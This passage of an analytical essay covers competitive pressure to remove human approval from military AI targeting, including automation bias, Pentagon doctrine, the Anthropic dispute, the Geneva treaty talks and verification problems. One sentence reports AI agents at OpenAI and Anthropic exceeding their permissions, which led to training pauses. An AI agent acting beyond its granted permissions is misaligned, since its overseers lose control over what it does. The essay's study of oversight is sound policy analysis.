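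For example, suppose full precautions would use up a lead of 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader takes 30 percent of full precautions, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to each team as its own, the leader can take 60 percent. In the model, teams can also become more reckless as they learn more about one another's progress. But the model assumes one winner takes everything, whereas most wars and markets have many rounds, and a competitor that loses one can often recover.

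### When approval becomes a formality

An army can require human approval and still leave the decision to the machine if the person approves whatever it proposes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch for rare failures and take over. But people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens, and they lose skills they don't practise. And if a firm installed the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person can't properly check its decisions as they happen.

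Checking also seems less worthwhile as a machine improves. Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each decision and catches half of the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong one time in ten, the reviewer catches an error about once an hour. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, the reviewer catches one every 100 hours. Paying the reviewer may then be a waste of money when the machine books restaurants, but not when it chooses targets for missiles.

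In experiments, people often accept wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Software reviewers may also be paying less attention. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes with a written comment from a person fell by almost half, although automated reviewers may have caught some of the problems first.

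The best-known military example comes from Gaza, where intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name marked by Lavender, a system for identifying suspected militants, according to a 2024 report in the Israeli magazine +972. They used that time mainly to check that the target was a man. The magazine's unnamed sources said they knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong. At that pace, an officer could approve 180 names an hour, including about 18 wrong ones. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

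Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the human in the loop is an illusion. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he argues that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. Everyone is happy if an operator correctly agrees with it, but correctly disagreeing changes nothing. An operator who wrongly overrules the machine may get the blame for letting an enemy escape, while one who wrongly agrees can blame the software.

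Hoskins goes too far, since the experienced radiologists still got nearly half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Employers can also reward people for disagreeing. Airport security staff see false images of weapons among the real X-rays, so their managers can measure how many they catch. An army could similarly mix known false targets into its list, though this would take some of the reviewers' time.

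An approval step that has become a formality is easy to abolish, because it causes delay without preventing accidents. In the example of the two armies, an army with such approval would lose 4 to accidents and 10 to a faster rival, for a total of −14. Removing approval would then improve its position by 10 instead of 6.

### Pressure from rivals and customers

The US military has made the argument from speed. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always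 in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the reply is compatible with the doctrine's account of a possible future.

The Pentagon has also tried to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 it announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

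Some evidence suggests that oversight is not keeping up. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. These findings are consistent with haste making people careless, but the sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and offices are short of staff for many reasons.

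The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a large customer can press a supplier to give up limits on autonomy. The company would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk. By September, officials were preparing to take all classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

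Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In October it was seeking a rehearing by the full federal appeals court in Washington, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported reconsideration, warning that the court's earlier decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

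The government has since broadened its demand. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

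The dispute is good evidence that a supplier can lose business by insisting on limits, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon is about to remove people from decisions. The government may want to set the limits itself rather than abolish them. Many people who want strict control of weapons would also object to a private company having the final say over an elected government.

In February 2026, competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the race that Armstrong and his co-authors described, in which a team without a lead risks losing if it takes precautions. However, the pledge concerned developing new models, not whether a person approves what an existing model does.

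Ukraine's long-term aim is to replace its soldiers in direct combat with autonomous systems, according to the CSIS report of March 2025. This would not necessarily remove people from decisions, since they could still choose targets from the safety of a bunker.

### Who has held back

Ukraine shows that a country can insist on human approval even in a war for survival. Its defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media. Ukraine probably has a stronger reason than any other country to drop human approval, since it is fighting a larger army that constantly jams its drones. Russia's V2U drone, however, reportedly chooses its own targets.

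One likely reason is that Ukraine's software still makes more mistakes than its pilots, and a mistake can kill Ukrainian troops. If so, Ukraine's losses from accidents are still closer to the 12 in the two-army example than to the 4. Better software could then weaken its reasons for restraint, even if its leaders' values stayed the same.

AI companies have also slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training after agents exceeded their permissions. These pauses contradict the simplest version of the race argument, in which nobody ever stops. But they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year while a rival overtook it, because they covered only part of each company's work and followed serious incidents that made carrying on look riskier.

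In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre objects to calling military competition in AI an "arms race". He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Countries may be racing to adopt it throughout their economies, as they once adopted industrial machinery, but that doesn't meet the traditional definition of an arms race. The distinction matters because a country that thinks it is in an arms race may rush weapons into service to keep up with a rival that isn't rushing its own.

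This is a good objection to the label, but it doesn't refute the claim that competition pushes people out of decisions. Scharre himself warns that military AI could lead to faster wars with less human control, and that the mere perception of a race could make countries cut corners on testing. Each army in the example removes human approval if it expects to gain from speed, even if neither is buying more weapons. The Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons have also become more specific since he wrote in 2021.

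### What the American directive requires

The main American rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces can use them. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected don't need this review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks.

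It is hard to tell how much the directive has constrained anyone. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or perhaps the rule was working because designers kept a person in the process to avoid the review. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has since released little information about how it applies the directive.

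In a June memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision, especially one that shortens testing or makes it harder for commanders to exercise judgment.

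Congress could make some of these requirements law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that operators be able to intervene, that weapons record how they select targets, and that the military collect reports of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But in the same draft the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it evidently wants more autonomous weapons as well as more control over them. The Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the funding for the office that would have to test these weapons.

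A government can restrain its own forces this way, but it can also change the rule if it thinks a rival is getting ahead. In the example, each army would give up the advantage of speed if it could be sure the other would do the same. That is the main military reason for seeking an international agreement.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Countries tried to start negotiating such an agreement in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. All 128 parties must agree to any decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), so one country can block it.

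More than 100 states wanted a new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, while a more widely supported proposal set a deadline of 2028. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. News reports differ on whether France and Germany want binding rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) lists both among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for such rules, while Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing the Guardian, says both argued for a non-binding agreement.

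The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Soldiers are not allowed to attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, but an ICRC legal adviser told WGCU that machines might not recognize the signals.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the United States proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines. Some states argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. Those laws already apply to autonomous weapons, so the dispute is over whether armies need more specific prohibitions.

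Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. It blocked the agenda on the first day, and its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker on the last night. Supporters of a treaty gave up on a binding protocol and offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to this wording too, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

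Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. But diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia acted in bad faith, while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept.

The conference gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. In 2028 they are to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Two more years of talks may not be enough, because any country that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block it again in 2028.

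Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as countries did for landmines in the 1990s and for cluster munitions in 2008. They would have plenty of participants, since 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Such a treaty wouldn't bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, and an army facing a rival outside the treaty would still have a reason to stop requiring human approval. But a treaty can influence countries that reject it. The United States never ratified the landmine ban, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile.

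### Why compliance is hard to check

Even a binding treaty would work only if countries could detect violations. Suppose the two armies agree to keep approval, accidents cost 4, and the numbers in the table apply to each month. An army that secretly removes approval gains 6 a month until its rival finds out and does the same, after which both lose 4 a month. Over a year, an army that is caught after one month finishes at −38, while one that hides it for five months finishes at +2. The agreement therefore holds only if each side expects to catch the other within about four months.

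Checking whether a country requires human approval would be hard, because the same weapon can work with or without it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could already operate fully autonomously and remain semi-autonomous only because of policy. A drone might wait for approval during an inspection, but its owner could change that setting as soon as the inspector left. By contrast, a country that promises to have no blinding lasers can't make one by updating another weapon's software.

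Inspectors would also need to examine more than the drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as part of an autonomous weapon system. This software may run on computers far from the battlefield. Armies would be reluctant to show it to an enemy, who could use it to learn how to deceive their weapons.

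Investigators can sometimes learn from a weapon's wreckage what it could do, as they did with Russian drones in Ukraine. But they get that evidence only after an attack, and a drone with an antenna for remote control may still have chosen its own target. Investigators could learn more from records of how the weapon selected its target, like those the Senate committee wants, but its owner would have to share them and could alter them first. Even a genuine record that someone approved the target doesn't show whether that person examined it or just pressed the button.

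A treaty could more easily limit something inspectors can see, such as drones built with no radio or cable link to an operator. Armies would then have to give up some of the drones that jammers can't stop, while their enemies could still build drones that have a link but don't need an operator.
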